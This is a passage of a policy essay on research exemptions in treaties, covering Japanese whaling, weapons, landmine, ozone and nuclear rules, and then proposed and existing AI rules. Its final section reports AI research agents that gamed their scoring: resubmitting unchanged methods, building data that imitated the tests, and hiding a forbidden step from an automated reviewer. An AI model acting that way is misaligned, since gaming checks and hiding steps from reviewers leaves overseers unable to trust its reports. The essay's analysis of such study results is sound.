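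The panel made 29 recommendations. It wanted Japan to work out how much the new data would improve whale management, and to compare lethal and non-lethal methods by calculation instead of mostly by description. Scientists could do the analysis with existing samples and new non-lethal fieldwork. The panel said a gap of two or three years in the data would do no serious harm, so Japan could finish this work before anyone decided whether to kill more whales.

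Japan refused to postpone killing whales. In its *Proponents' preliminary response to the Report of the Expert Panel*, the government argued that only 13 of the recommendations concerned the need for killing or the sample size, and gave priority to five of them. It also objected that the panel seemed to want proof that every conceivable alternative had failed, including techniques that did not yet exist. Japan thought it reasonable to judge the existing non-lethal methods and, if they fell short, to kill whales while testing better ones.

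This argument had some support in the judgment, because the court had declined to limit killing to cases where no other method would work. But the panel had asked for a pause of two or three years, not endless testing, and had explained why the research could tolerate the delay. Japan mainly replied that it had already completed its review of alternatives.

Japan also set four tests that a non-lethal method had to pass before it could replace killing. The method had to yield the same kind of data, in sufficient quantity and quality, at a "realistic and reasonable" cost. The cost test is a weak point because killing whales produces meat to sell and firing biopsy darts does not. The court had already criticised Japan for letting funding influence JARPA II.

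The full Scientific Committee considered Japan's extra calculations in May and June 2015. It agreed that Japan had made substantial progress on several recommendations, but called the results preliminary and the documentation incomplete. Age data would reduce the uncertainty in estimates of future recruitment (the number of young whales joining the population), but Japan had not yet shown that this would much improve conservation or management. Members remained divided over whether Japan needed to kill whales at all.

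The committee also found that Japan would probably need more than 333 whales a year to detect changes as reliably as it wanted. The panel had already suspected that this was too few, perhaps by a considerable margin. The criticism was awkward for opponents of whaling, since the obvious way to fix an undersized sample is to kill more animals. The alternative is to decide that the answer isn't worth killing that many whales. The panel could not choose between these options because Japan had not shown how much the answer would help managers.

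The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Result of the International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee (SC) review* (2015) lists the committee's finding of "substantial progress" first among its conclusions. Japan kept the target at 333, and the fleet left on 1 December 2015, as Nonomiya reported for Bloomberg. It killed 333 whales that season, including 200 pregnant females, according to Eco-Business' *Japan kills 333 whales, including 200 pregnant females*. The number of pregnant whales caused an outcry, but it does not suggest that the crews targeted them, because most mature female minke whales are pregnant in any year and even a random sample would include many.

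### Japan limits the court's jurisdiction

On 6 October 2015, two months before the fleet sailed, Japan changed the declaration by which it accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction. The new version excludes any dispute about "research on, or conservation, management or exploitation of, living resources of the sea". Australia had brought its case under the old declaration, so neither Australia nor any other state could challenge NEWREP-A the same way.

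A state may amend its declaration, and others have done so to protect their fisheries. Canada added an exception in 1994 before it began seizing foreign fishing boats outside its waters, and the court later held that it could not hear Spain's complaint about one of the seizures. Japan said that the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea offered a better forum for such disputes because it has specific rules on marine life and allows scientific experts to take part. That convention provides for compulsory rulings in some disputes, so Japan's high-seas whaling was still open to some legal challenge. But a case under that convention would have needed a new legal basis, since its tribunals mainly apply the law of the sea and not Article VIII of the whaling convention.

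No state brought a case against NEWREP-A. Instead, 33 states made a formal diplomatic protest, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Japan's latest whaling plan is denounced as unscientific*. NEWREP-A was a stronger programme than JARPA II on paper, and a court might have upheld it. The best evidence against it would have been the panel's findings and Japan's refusal to pause. Under Japan's new declaration, the court's test for research whaling would bind Japan only as far as Japan chose to apply it.

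### Tighter review without a veto

In September 2014 the whaling commission tried to incorporate the judgment into its own procedures. By 35 votes to 20, with five abstentions, it adopted a resolution telling its Scientific Committee to examine whether a programme's methods and sample sizes were reasonable for its aims. It also asked governments to issue no new permits until the committee had reviewed the plan and the commission had considered the results. The commission met only every two years, so complying would have kept Japan's ships at home until at least late 2016.

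Japan voted against the resolution. Its chief cabinet secretary, Yoshihide Suga, called the result "extremely regrettable" and said preparations for a new hunt would continue, according to the South China Morning Post's *Japan to start new 'research whaling' in Antarctic, despite IWC resolution*. The expert panel took the resolution into account in its review, but Japan did not wait for the commission's next meeting.

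In October 2016 the commission adopted another resolution, by 34 votes to 17 with ten abstentions. It set up a standing working group to study the committee's reports on research permits and advise the commission, which could then state its own view of each programme even when the committee's reports were divided. That view would not bind Japan. The Antarctic hunt went ahead that winter with the same target.

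### The sei whale case

The next successful challenge came under a different treaty, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), which restricts trade in the species it lists. For the most threatened species, it also restricts "introduction from the sea", meaning landing an animal taken in waters that belong to no state. The landing state must first certify that nobody will use the specimen for primarily commercial purposes.

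Japan's North Pacific fleet was taking sei whales on the high seas and landing the meat for sale. Officials issued CITES certificates on the ground that the whales were for research. The CITES parties had already agreed on a stricter test, under which a use counts as primarily commercial unless its non-commercial side clearly predominates. Scientists kept small samples of each sei whale, while tonnes of meat went to market. In October 2018 the CITES Standing Committee, which oversees compliance between full conferences, concluded that Japan was breaking the rule against landing the whales for primarily commercial purposes. Japan agreed to stop landing sei whales from the high seas while it dealt with the finding.

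The whaling convention's research exemption depends on why a crew killed the whale, so selling the meat did not by itself count against Japan. Under CITES, the test is what the owner will do with the specimen after landing it, which outsiders can learn from sales records without having to judge sample sizes.

Japan had certified its own landings, just as it had issued its own whaling permits. But CITES, unlike the whaling commission, had a committee that could reject a party's reading of the rules and recommend that other countries suspend wildlife trade with it. Japan could therefore have lost trade in other species, a penalty that critical resolutions in the whaling commission did not carry.

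The ruling applied to only part of the hunt. CITES lets states opt out of the controls on particular species by entering reservations. Japan had done so for minke, fin and Bryde's whales, so CITES could not stop it from landing Antarctic minke meat. Its reservation for sei whales did not cover the North Pacific population.

### Withdrawal and present whaling

In September 2018, a few weeks before the CITES decision, Japan asked the whaling commission to allow commercial catch limits for abundant species and to relax its voting rules. Members rejected the package 41 to 27. On 26 December Suga announced that Japan would leave the convention, saying the meeting had shown that supporters of sustainable whaling and supporters of full protection could not coexist in the commission. The withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and commercial whaling ships sailed the next day.

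Japan ended both research programmes and said it would hunt only in its own territorial sea and exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. The Institute of Cetacean Research says NEWREP-A was "halted prematurely" after the 2018/19 season. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had planned for it to run until 2026/27.

Leaving the convention freed Japan from the moratorium but removed its right to issue permits under Article VIII. The Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to work through international organisations to conserve whales, so hunting on the high seas from outside the commission would have been hard to defend. It could also have led to a case before the tribunals Japan had recommended in 2015. Whaling in its own waters was legally safer, though critics argue that the duty to work through the commission applies there too. It also avoided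 the CITES problem, because a whale caught in Japan's zone does not count as an introduction from the sea.

The Fisheries Agency now sets the quotas. For 2020, the first full year, it allowed whalers to catch 383 whales: 187 Bryde's, 171 minke and 25 sei. In 2024 it added fin whales with a quota of 59, and crews killed 30 that year. The minke quota for 2026 is 145, according to Japan Today's *Japan lands 1st catch of year as whaling season begins off Hokkaido*. In 2025 whalers caught 88 of a permitted 144 minke whales.

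The moratorium has remained in place since Japan left the commission. At the commission's 2024 meeting in Lima, Antigua and Barbuda withdrew a proposal to overturn it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Plan to overturn commercial whaling moratorium sinks in Peru*. Members instead adopted a European Union resolution supporting the ban. A proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic won 40 votes to 14, just short of the three-quarters it needed, according to The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling*.

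Antigua and Barbuda brought new proposals against the moratorium to the next meeting, in Hobart, according to Alto Adige's *Alla riunione della Commissione per la caccia alle balene spinte anti moratoria*. The moratorium was still in force when the meeting closed on 2 October 2026, and the sanctuary had failed again, by four votes. Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* reports that conservation groups blame an alliance of African and Caribbean states, which they say Japan assembled to represent its interests after it left the commission. However, Japan had allies among these states long before 2019, and they may have their own reasons to oppose sanctuaries.

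### Did the ruling end Antarctic whaling?

Japan has not hunted whales in the Antarctic since early 2019, but its catches make it harder to believe that the court's ruling was the reason.

| Antarctic seasons | Whales killed per season |
|---|---|
| JARPA II, all nine seasons (2005/06–2013/14) | 435 on average |
| Last four seasons of JARPA II | About 200 on average |
| 2014/15 | 0 |
| NEWREP-A (2015/16–2018/19) | 333 |
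| Since 2019/20 | 0 |

The target under NEWREP-A was 333 whales a season, about a third of the old one. Japan had rarely come close to the old target, but it met the new one every season. It killed 1,332 whales in the four seasons after it resumed hunting, compared with about 790 in the four before the judgment. The increase was partly because the fleet met less obstruction. Sea Shepherd, whose activists had disrupted several earlier hunts, gave up its Antarctic campaign in 2017. The ruling's only immediate effect on the number of whales killed in the Antarctic was one season without a hunt.

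The ruling probably made research whaling less attractive in the longer run. Japan now had to publish its calculations, defend them before outside experts and accept a smaller maximum catch. It already faced weak demand for whale meat, the cost of sending a fleet to the Antarctic and an ageing factory ship. If the programme had been cheap and popular, Japan could have continued it under NEWREP-A for the full twelve years.

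Japan stayed in the convention for five years after the judgment and designed two programmes to fit it. It left only after the commission had refused to allow commercial whaling, and the government gave that refusal as its reason. This timing also counts against the argument that the ruling did harm by driving out the most important research whaler. The CITES finding may have contributed to Japan's departure, since it had cut off the sei whale meat two months earlier, but by then Japan had wanted to return to commercial whaling for three decades.

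Japan's departure weakened international control, since the commission can no longer review Japan's plans before a hunt, and Japan could add fin whales to its quota without a vote. But Japan now kills fewer whales. It killed 637 under its two research programmes in the last year before it announced its withdrawal, and about 300 in 2020, its first full year of commercial whaling. The catch also shifted from Antarctic minke whales to Bryde's whales in the North Pacific, so some populations benefited more than others.

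Japan could still return to Antarctic whaling. In 2024 its whaling company began operating a new factory ship, the *Kangei Maru*, with enough range to reach the Antarctic. If the government sent the ship there, it would have to rejoin the convention before it could claim that the hunt was research under Article VIII.

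## Which rules separate exemptions that held from those that were abused?

The biological, chemical and whaling treaties all exempt research, but states have treated the exemptions very differently. The table compares the treaties' rules and ends with what happened under each.

| Feature | Biological weapons | Schedule 1 chemicals | Whaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that work qualifies | The state doing the work | The state, subject to checks by the OPCW | The state issuing the permit |
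| Limit on amount | None | One tonne per country, with lower limits for smaller sites | None, except what the permit sets |
| Limit on sites | None | One small-scale facility, plus approved exceptions | None |
| Review before work starts | None | 180 days' notice of a new plant, but no outside approval | Scientific Committee comments, but cannot block |
| Reporting | Yearly declarations, often missing | Yearly declarations, before and after the work | Permits and results go to the commission |
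| Inspection | None | Routine visits to declared plants | No international inspectorate |
| Income from exempt work | Usually none | Small sales of medicines and test samples | Sale of the meat |
| End date | None | None | None in the treaty |
| Court or complaint route | Consultation, or a Security Council complaint open to veto | Executive Council and challenge inspections | International Court of Justice, if both states accept it |
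| Leaving the treaty | Three months' notice, with reasons | 90 days' notice, with reasons | Notice by 1 January takes effect on 30 June, without reasons |
| Record | Secret weapons programmes and open disputes | No known diversion from declared plants, but poisonings with agents made elsewhere | Large hunts that one court ruling found unlawful |

### What the abused exemptions had in common

Several of these features cannot explain why some exemptions held and others were abused. None of the three treaties sets an end date for its exemption, and all three have some form of reporting. Only the whaling treaty had prior expert review, yet Japan more than doubled its minke target before the experts had assessed its previous programme.

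Withdrawal rules do not explain much either. They are nearly the same in the two weapons treaties, and no state has left either one. The whaling convention is the easiest to leave, but a government that can leave in six months has less reason to disguise what it is doing. Japan continued research whaling for more than thirty years before leaving.

Unlike the other two conventions, the chemical convention sets the limits itself and sends inspectors to check them. Wasil and colleagues, who compared five security agreements, consider inspection vital to the work of the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and they think its absence undermined the biological convention. A lack of inspection explains the Soviet case well but the whaling case poorly, since Japan announced its targets in advance.

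The whaling convention needed a limit on research catches that the whaling countries did not set themselves. If it had capped them at 50 whales a year for each country, twice Japan's average before the moratorium, Japan's 1987 plan to kill 825 minke whales would have been plainly unlawful, without any argument about what counts as research. A cap would have done much less to stop Biopreparat, because a government that hides a weapons programme will also lie about how much it makes. The chemical convention needs both its limits and its inspectors, since either one alone leaves an obvious way to cheat.

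The size of the exemption also matters. The one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals that a state may keep could kill a great many people, but it is about 0.001 per cent of the stockpiles that states declared and destroyed, and it would not equip an army. By contrast, the first season of JARPA II caught 44 per cent as many minke whales as Japan's last commercial season in the Antarctic, so a whaling industry could survive, though poorly, on the exemption alone.

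Income is best seen as part of the same problem. Research whalers sold their meat to the same customers as commercial whalers, so the exemption supplied meat that the moratorium was meant to keep off the market. But a state may want something other than money from an exemption, such as the weapons the Soviet military wanted.

If this explanation is right, an exemption should hold best when outsiders set its limit, when they can check compliance, and when the permitted amount is too small to serve the banned purpose. Three other treaties give some idea of which of these conditions is essential.

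### Landmines kept for training

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. People who clear minefields need live mines to test detectors and practise disposal, so Article 3 lets a state keep some for developing and teaching those techniques, up to the "minimum number absolutely necessary". The treaty gives no figure and has no inspectorate, so the exemption looks more like the one for biological weapons than the one for chemical weapons.

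Landmine Monitor (2025), a yearly survey by anti-landmine campaigners, counted 62 states that still held mines under Article 3. Bangladesh and Finland each had more than 12,000, and another 21 states had more than 1,000 each, so these 23 states held over 45,000 in total. Negotiators in 1997 had generally thought of the minimum as hundreds or thousands, not tens of thousands.

Some of these mines probably serve no purpose. According to *Article 3*, a page on the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's website, 18 states that had declared retained mines had sent no updated report for several years by the end of the treaty's 2024 review conference. Nine others had reported the same total year after year. Blowing up mines in training reduces a stock, so a constant total suggests that the mines are sitting in a depot, although an instructor can also bury the same disarmed mine many times to test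 detectors.

The parties have tried to tighten the rule without changing the text. In 2019 they agreed that each state would review its stock every year, destroy any surplus, and report on use by 30 April, and that they would look for alternatives to live mines. Some states, including Australia, Brazil and Chile, have given up all their live mines, and Angola disposed of its last 511 in 2024.

States have been careless with Article 3, but there is little sign that any has used it to keep an arsenal. Greece and Ukraine kept military stocks long after their 2008 and 2010 deadlines for destroying them, but that openly breached a different article. The parties can also raise complaints about each other. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes how Thailand did this in July 2025, asking Cambodia through the United Nations Secretary-General about mines in the ground on their border,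 not about training stocks. Cambodia replied in October and denies laying the mines.

Governments that wanted mines for fighting left the treaty rather than use the exemption. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew because of the threat from Russia. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), which reports on the survey's 2026 edition, Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028. Finland's 12,000 training mines would have provided about nine per kilometre of its border with Russia.

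Ukraine tried to suspend the treaty instead. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that the other parties concluded the treaty does not allow suspension, but the 2026 survey found that Ukraine was using and producing mines anyway. The Mine Ban Treaty is in serious trouble, but its training exemption has almost nothing to do with that. This suggests that an exemption can survive vague wording and weak reporting if the amounts involved are too small to be militarily useful.

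### Ozone-depleting chemicals in the laboratory

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and insulating foam. Chemists still need small amounts as solvents and for biochemical research. Laboratories may also need pure samples to calibrate the equipment they use for legally required tests of air, water and soil, according to *Extension of the Laboratory and Analytical Use Exemption*, a notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The parties therefore created a worldwide exemption for laboratory and analytical uses in 1994.

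The conditions apply mostly to the product. UNEP's *Annex II* requires a purity of 99.5 per cent for CFCs and carbon tetrachloride, and 99 per cent for some other substances. Suppliers must use small reclosable containers, high-pressure cylinders of less than three litres, or glass ampoules of 10 millilitres or less. Labels must restrict the contents to laboratory use. Suppliers do not have to look into customers' motives, because these rules make the product a bad buy for other uses. A foam maker buying a tonne of CFC-11 would need more than 200 of the largest permitted containers and would pay for purity it did not need.

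Governments also report every year on each substance they produce under the exemption. Under the American version of the rules, reposted by CustomsMobile, the report covers the substance's purity and quantity, the application or test standard that requires it, and progress towards eliminating that use. Reporting progress matters because laboratories often use a banned solvent only to comply with a written test method. UNEP's *Decision XXXI/5* recalls that the parties had twice asked governments to urge their standards bodies to review such methods and adopt substitutes where possible.

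As substitutes appeared, the parties to the Montreal Protocol removed uses from its laboratory exemption. They took out forensic fingerprinting and tests for oil and grease in water, and later, according to UNEP's list, tests for organic matter in coal. They also excluded most uses of methyl bromide, a pesticide, including field trials. The parties judge substitutes together, and a laboratory that disagrees cannot simply carry on, whereas Japan decided for itself whether its whale research required killing whales.

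The exemption used to have an end date, but that did less to narrow it than removing particular uses did. The parties repeatedly extended it, and the American rules that put it into effect were due to expire in 2007 and later in 2021. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2021) then extended it indefinitely, in line with a decision by the parties, except for uses that the agency has identified as nonessential. An expiry date makes governments look at an exemption again, but they can renew it each time with little argument.

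Large-scale cheating took place outside the laboratory exemption. In 2018 a team led by the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers had been using the chemical illegally.

Income alone does not lead to abuse of an exemption. Companies make money by selling these chemicals to laboratories, but the ban was never meant to close that market.

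### Peaceful nuclear explosions

Exempting small amounts works for chemicals and mines because a small amount is much less useful than a large one. This is not true of nuclear explosions. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig harbours and release natural gas. The United States carried out 27 tests for this purpose, and the Soviet Union carried out more than 120 explosions.

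Article V of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty promised countries without nuclear weapons a share in any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. Article II forbids these countries to make "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", so a nuclear power would supply and fire the charge under international observation, at a low price that excluded the cost of research. In theory, a country could have a harbour dug this way without learning how to make a bomb.

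No country ever used Article V to obtain a nuclear explosion, so the article was never tested against abuse. But states outside the treaty could also claim that their explosions were peaceful. On 18 May 1974 India, which had not joined, exploded a device beneath the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States.

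The supply agreements allowed only peaceful uses, but India itself judged which uses were peaceful. Canada had warned in 1971 that it would not accept a nuclear explosion as a peaceful use, and it suspended nuclear cooperation after India's 1974 explosion. India could answer that the great powers also called such explosions peaceful. Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb. India openly tested weapons the following year.

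A limit on quantity would not have helped, because one successful explosion tells a country that its design works. An inspector could not have determined a device's purpose by examining it, because the same charge can make a crater or destroy a city. Exporting countries responded by requiring buyers to promise not to use nuclear supplies for any explosive device, whatever its purpose.

A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and a companion treaty of 1976 put the same limit on individual peaceful explosions. Neither country could then carry out a larger weapons test by calling it peaceful. Equal limits are useful where a permitted act and a forbidden one are physically the same, but they work only if the treaty still allows some of the activity it restricts.

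The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has no exemption for peaceful explosions. Article I prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". China had argued for a peaceful exemption during the negotiations and settled for a review clause. After ten years, a party may ask a review conference to consider permitting peaceful explosions, but the conference can act only by consensus, and any amendment would have to rule out military benefits. In 2000 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to interpret that treaty's Article V in light of the test ban.

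The test ban has never entered into force, so its lack of an exemption has never been legally tested. Negotiators also gave up little by refusing one, because by 1996 both big programmes had ended after years of high costs, contaminated ground and disappointing results. If nuclear excavation had become a profitable industry, they would have found a complete ban much harder to agree on.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison

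Six exemptions are too few to isolate the effect of any one rule, especially with ten features to compare. Someone who thought reporting or complaint procedures mattered most could probably make the same history fit. Cases where the exemption was hardly used, such as Article V, add little evidence.

The treaties also differ in ways unrelated to their exemptions. Microbes reproduce, unlike nerve agent. Scientists can detect illegal CFCs from the other side of the world by sampling the air, but they can't find a hidden stock of anthrax that way. The Soviet Union joined the biological convention during the Cold War, while it was expanding its weapons programme. Governments finished the chemical convention after the Cold War, when the two largest owners of chemical weapons had already agreed to destroy most of theirs. The chemical exemption might have a better record because fewer members of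 that convention wanted to cheat.

Willingness to comply may also explain the rules themselves, because governments accept strict limits most easily on things they no longer want. The United States agreed to inspection of its chemical plants but rejected the protocol for biology, partly to protect defence projects it meant to continue. If states keep loose rules for the activities they care about, loose rules and abuse will appear together even when the rules make little difference.

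Undetected cheating could change the record entirely. In 1985 the biological exemption might have seemed to be holding reasonably well, because there were American accusations against the Soviet Union and a disputed anthrax outbreak but no confirmed violation. A defector and then the collapse of the Soviet Union showed otherwise. The good record of declared chemical plants is also open to doubt, because inspectors could miss the loss of a few grams. Research whaling looks bad partly because Japan hunted openly and published its catches.

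Some exemptions may also have held because nobody wanted to abuse them. The rules on laboratory bottles deserve little credit for stopping abuse by foam makers, who had cheaper illegal supplies. Similarly, training mines are of little use to an army that needs millions. But this objection partly supports the argument about size. People did want CFCs and mines, and they ignored the exemptions because they could get too little from them. Drafters can often control how much an exemption offers, even though they cannot control how badly states want the banned thing.

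The most convincing evidence comes from changes in the rules for a single country, since its aims and industry stay much the same. Japan cut its Antarctic minke target by more than half after the court demanded reasons for the figure, and it agreed to stop landing sei whales from the high seas after the committee overseeing the wildlife trade treaty rejected its certificates. In both cases an outside body had gained the power to refuse Japan's explanation. However, this evidence covers only one government, which was defending an industry that was already losing customers.

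## What do proposed and existing AI rules exempt for research?

A ban on AI development would need a research exemption because safety researchers now use many of the methods the ban would forbid. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Such rules are meant to prevent a feedback loop in which each AI model helps build a more capable successor. But AI systems also work on alignment, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend, and much of that work involves training models too.

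The main argument for using AI systems this way comes from *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The most capable models already help develop their successors, so alignment research needs some way to keep up.

### AI systems as safety researchers

Some of the best evidence that AI systems can do this work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). The study covered ten kinds of model misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer harmful requests). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes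 on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public safety tests, and the agent used the score to plan its next attempt.

The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that training closed. A model that rose from 40 to 85 out of 100 would have closed 45 of 60 possible points, or 75 per cent. The agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on another test the agents did not know about.

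Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with 2.5 years' experience on average, to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for the same tests. Their proposals covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. The difference in cost is stronger evidence for the agents, which cost about $4 an hour each to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

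In a further experiment, Anthropic had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, train a stronger one, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of the company's alignment training. In 60 hours Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. An AI system improving a more capable one is close to what the Beijing scientists wanted to restrict, although Sonnet 5 improved the stronger model's behaviour, not its ability.

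An inspector would find it hard to confirm that difference. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly lowered a model's scores for knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but had no reason to reject methods that raised them. Someone enforcing a ban would need to check for increases. Anthropic has also published the system's code, and users could apply it directly to capability research by replacing the safety tests with programming tests, for example.

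A monitor found agents cheating in 39 of about 1,600 runs, or 2.4 per cent. Some resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, some built training data that imitated the tests, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. The reviewer and the monitor were also Opus 4.8. People set the rules of the experiment, but a model approved each training method before it ran, so it is unclear whether the study would have met the Beijing scientists' condition of explicit human approval.

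The study also provides little evidence about safety research that is hard to score. It used failures with public tests partly because errors there are easier to catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vaguer tasks, in which people and AI systems could both miss the same systematic errors. Developers would then be confident that they had made the next model safe when they had not, even if no AI system had tried to sabotage the work. If the argument is right, the case for exempting automated research is stronger for problems that researchers can already measure than for the ones that worry them most.

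### The draft superintelligence treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt advanced AI development, has drafted one of the most detailed proposals for a ban. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, would prohibit artificial superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A new International Superintelligence Agency would enforce the ban.

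The draft sorts training runs by size, much as the chemical convention sorts laboratories by weight. It measures size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that a training run performs:

- Anyone may conduct a run below 10²² FLOP without oversight.
- Governments must report a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it starts, with the training code and supervised access to the data. The agency may refuse it, monitor it or order a pause.
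- Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are banned, as is further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP.

A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 of the H100 chips common in AI data centres. The upper limit is about a third of the compute the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

These limits apply regardless of purpose unless the agency grants an exception. The draft allows "specific carveouts" for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The agency's director-general must deem the activity safe, and two-thirds of a 15-member Executive Council must approve the exception. If every member votes, six can block it. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council would have seats on the Executive Council, but no veto. An exception can even permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under the agency's supervision.

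The draft lists safety evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, but not alignment training. The council could approve alignment work as one of the "other activities", but researchers would not be entitled to an exception.

Under Article II, the agency is to assume that anyone who breaks the limits without approval aims to create superintelligence. A laboratory that secretly trained a 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP model to study deception could not defend itself by showing its research notes. The presumption could have serious consequences, because the draft allows military strikes, as a last resort, against activities aimed at building superintelligence.

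### Where alignment research would fall

Limits on training would not stop researchers from finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount of computation, so Article VIII also restricts research. It covers any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would make them more capable or make AI development more efficient. The agency's Research Controls division would classify such research as Controlled or Banned. Governments would have to monitor Controlled research and let the division review it.

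The article does not exempt safety work and gives no criteria for distinguishing Controlled from Banned research. The division could move the boundary between the two in response to requests from researchers. Elsewhere the draft lets governments make voluntary contributions to alignment research, so its drafters evidently expected some to continue. They probably expected the riskier projects to be classed as Controlled, but the division would decide that case by case.

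Much safety research would fall outside the article, because the definition of frontier methods excludes techniques that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. Researchers could therefore keep questioning existing models and could probably keep studying their internal workings. The difficult cases are experiments that train models.

The training limits would not affect the small-model experiments in the Anthropic study. Half an hour on the study's chip comes to at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a five-thousandth of the amount anyone may use freely. A method that only made a model more honest might also be unrestricted under Article VIII, since it would improve neither capability nor efficiency. But Anthropic described the method that Sonnet 5 found, which needed only about 2,400 training examples, as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment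 procedure. Read literally, Article VIII restricts that method because it makes AI development more efficient, and a safety team would have to ask whether its result was Controlled or Banned.

The draft also does not directly limit the use of models trained before the ban as researchers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain why in MIRI's longer paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They thought that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence much just by running, but that models able to automate a substantial part of AI development would require more invasive controls. The Anthropic results do not prove that models have reached that point, but they make the earlier assumption less safe than it was in 2025.

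### The stricter and looser parts of the longer paper

Scher and colleagues kept the same FLOP thresholds but changed who decides and what counts as restricted research.

| Rule | Website draft | Longer paper |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 states | The United States and China at first |
| Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved if the agency does not respond or extend its review within 30 days | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
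| Carve-outs | Two-thirds vote of the council | Granted by a technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
| Restricted work on algorithms | Any gain in capability or efficiency from better frontier methods | Significant gains towards superintelligence, or dramatic savings in computation |
| Research expressly permitted | None | Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis |

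The paper's narrower definition would help alignment researchers. Sonnet 5's method saved a lot of training data, but alignment is only one stage of building a model, so the saving in total computation might not count as dramatic. The explicit permission for applied research does not help alignment researchers, because they study how general-purpose models behave.

The paper is stricter about new techniques. Runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would treat an unlisted method as evidence that someone had done restricted research. The inventors of a new alignment technique could test it on small models, but the technical body would have to add it to the list before they could try it on anything larger. American and Chinese officials could each refuse to add it, without having to say whether they doubted the method's purpose or only its safety.

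Scher and colleagues address automated alignment research as an objection to their plan. Some people argue that a short pause would be enough if AI systems could quickly solve alignment. They concede that this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today, but call it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". Early systems might not be good enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The systems doing the research might also be misaligned.

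This disagreement is mainly about time. MIRI wants a halt that could last decades, which would give people time to do the research at their own pace. Its paper would lift the ban only if, among other conditions, the alignment field had a "years-long track record" of solving such problems. Fast, automated research matters more if the ban is likely to collapse after a few years or if a secret project could evade it, and the paper acknowledges that either could happen. A government that doubted the ban would last would have good reason to want a broader safety exemption, but such an exemption would also make the ban easier to evade.

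### Europe's adopted rules

The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention already contain research exemptions. Neither bans AI development in general, and neither distinguishes safety research from work that makes models more capable.

The AI Act has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions.

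The small models in the Anthropic study would probably fall under Article 2(8), since nobody planned to release them. Claude would be difficult to exempt under Article 2(6) because, although it did research in the study, it is also a commercial product, so research is not its sole purpose. A harder case is a powerful model that a company never sells but uses inside its own laboratories to design the next one. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, which suggests that some internal systems are covered. But the company could argue that a system used only for AI research has research as its sole purpose, whether it makes later models safer or more capable.

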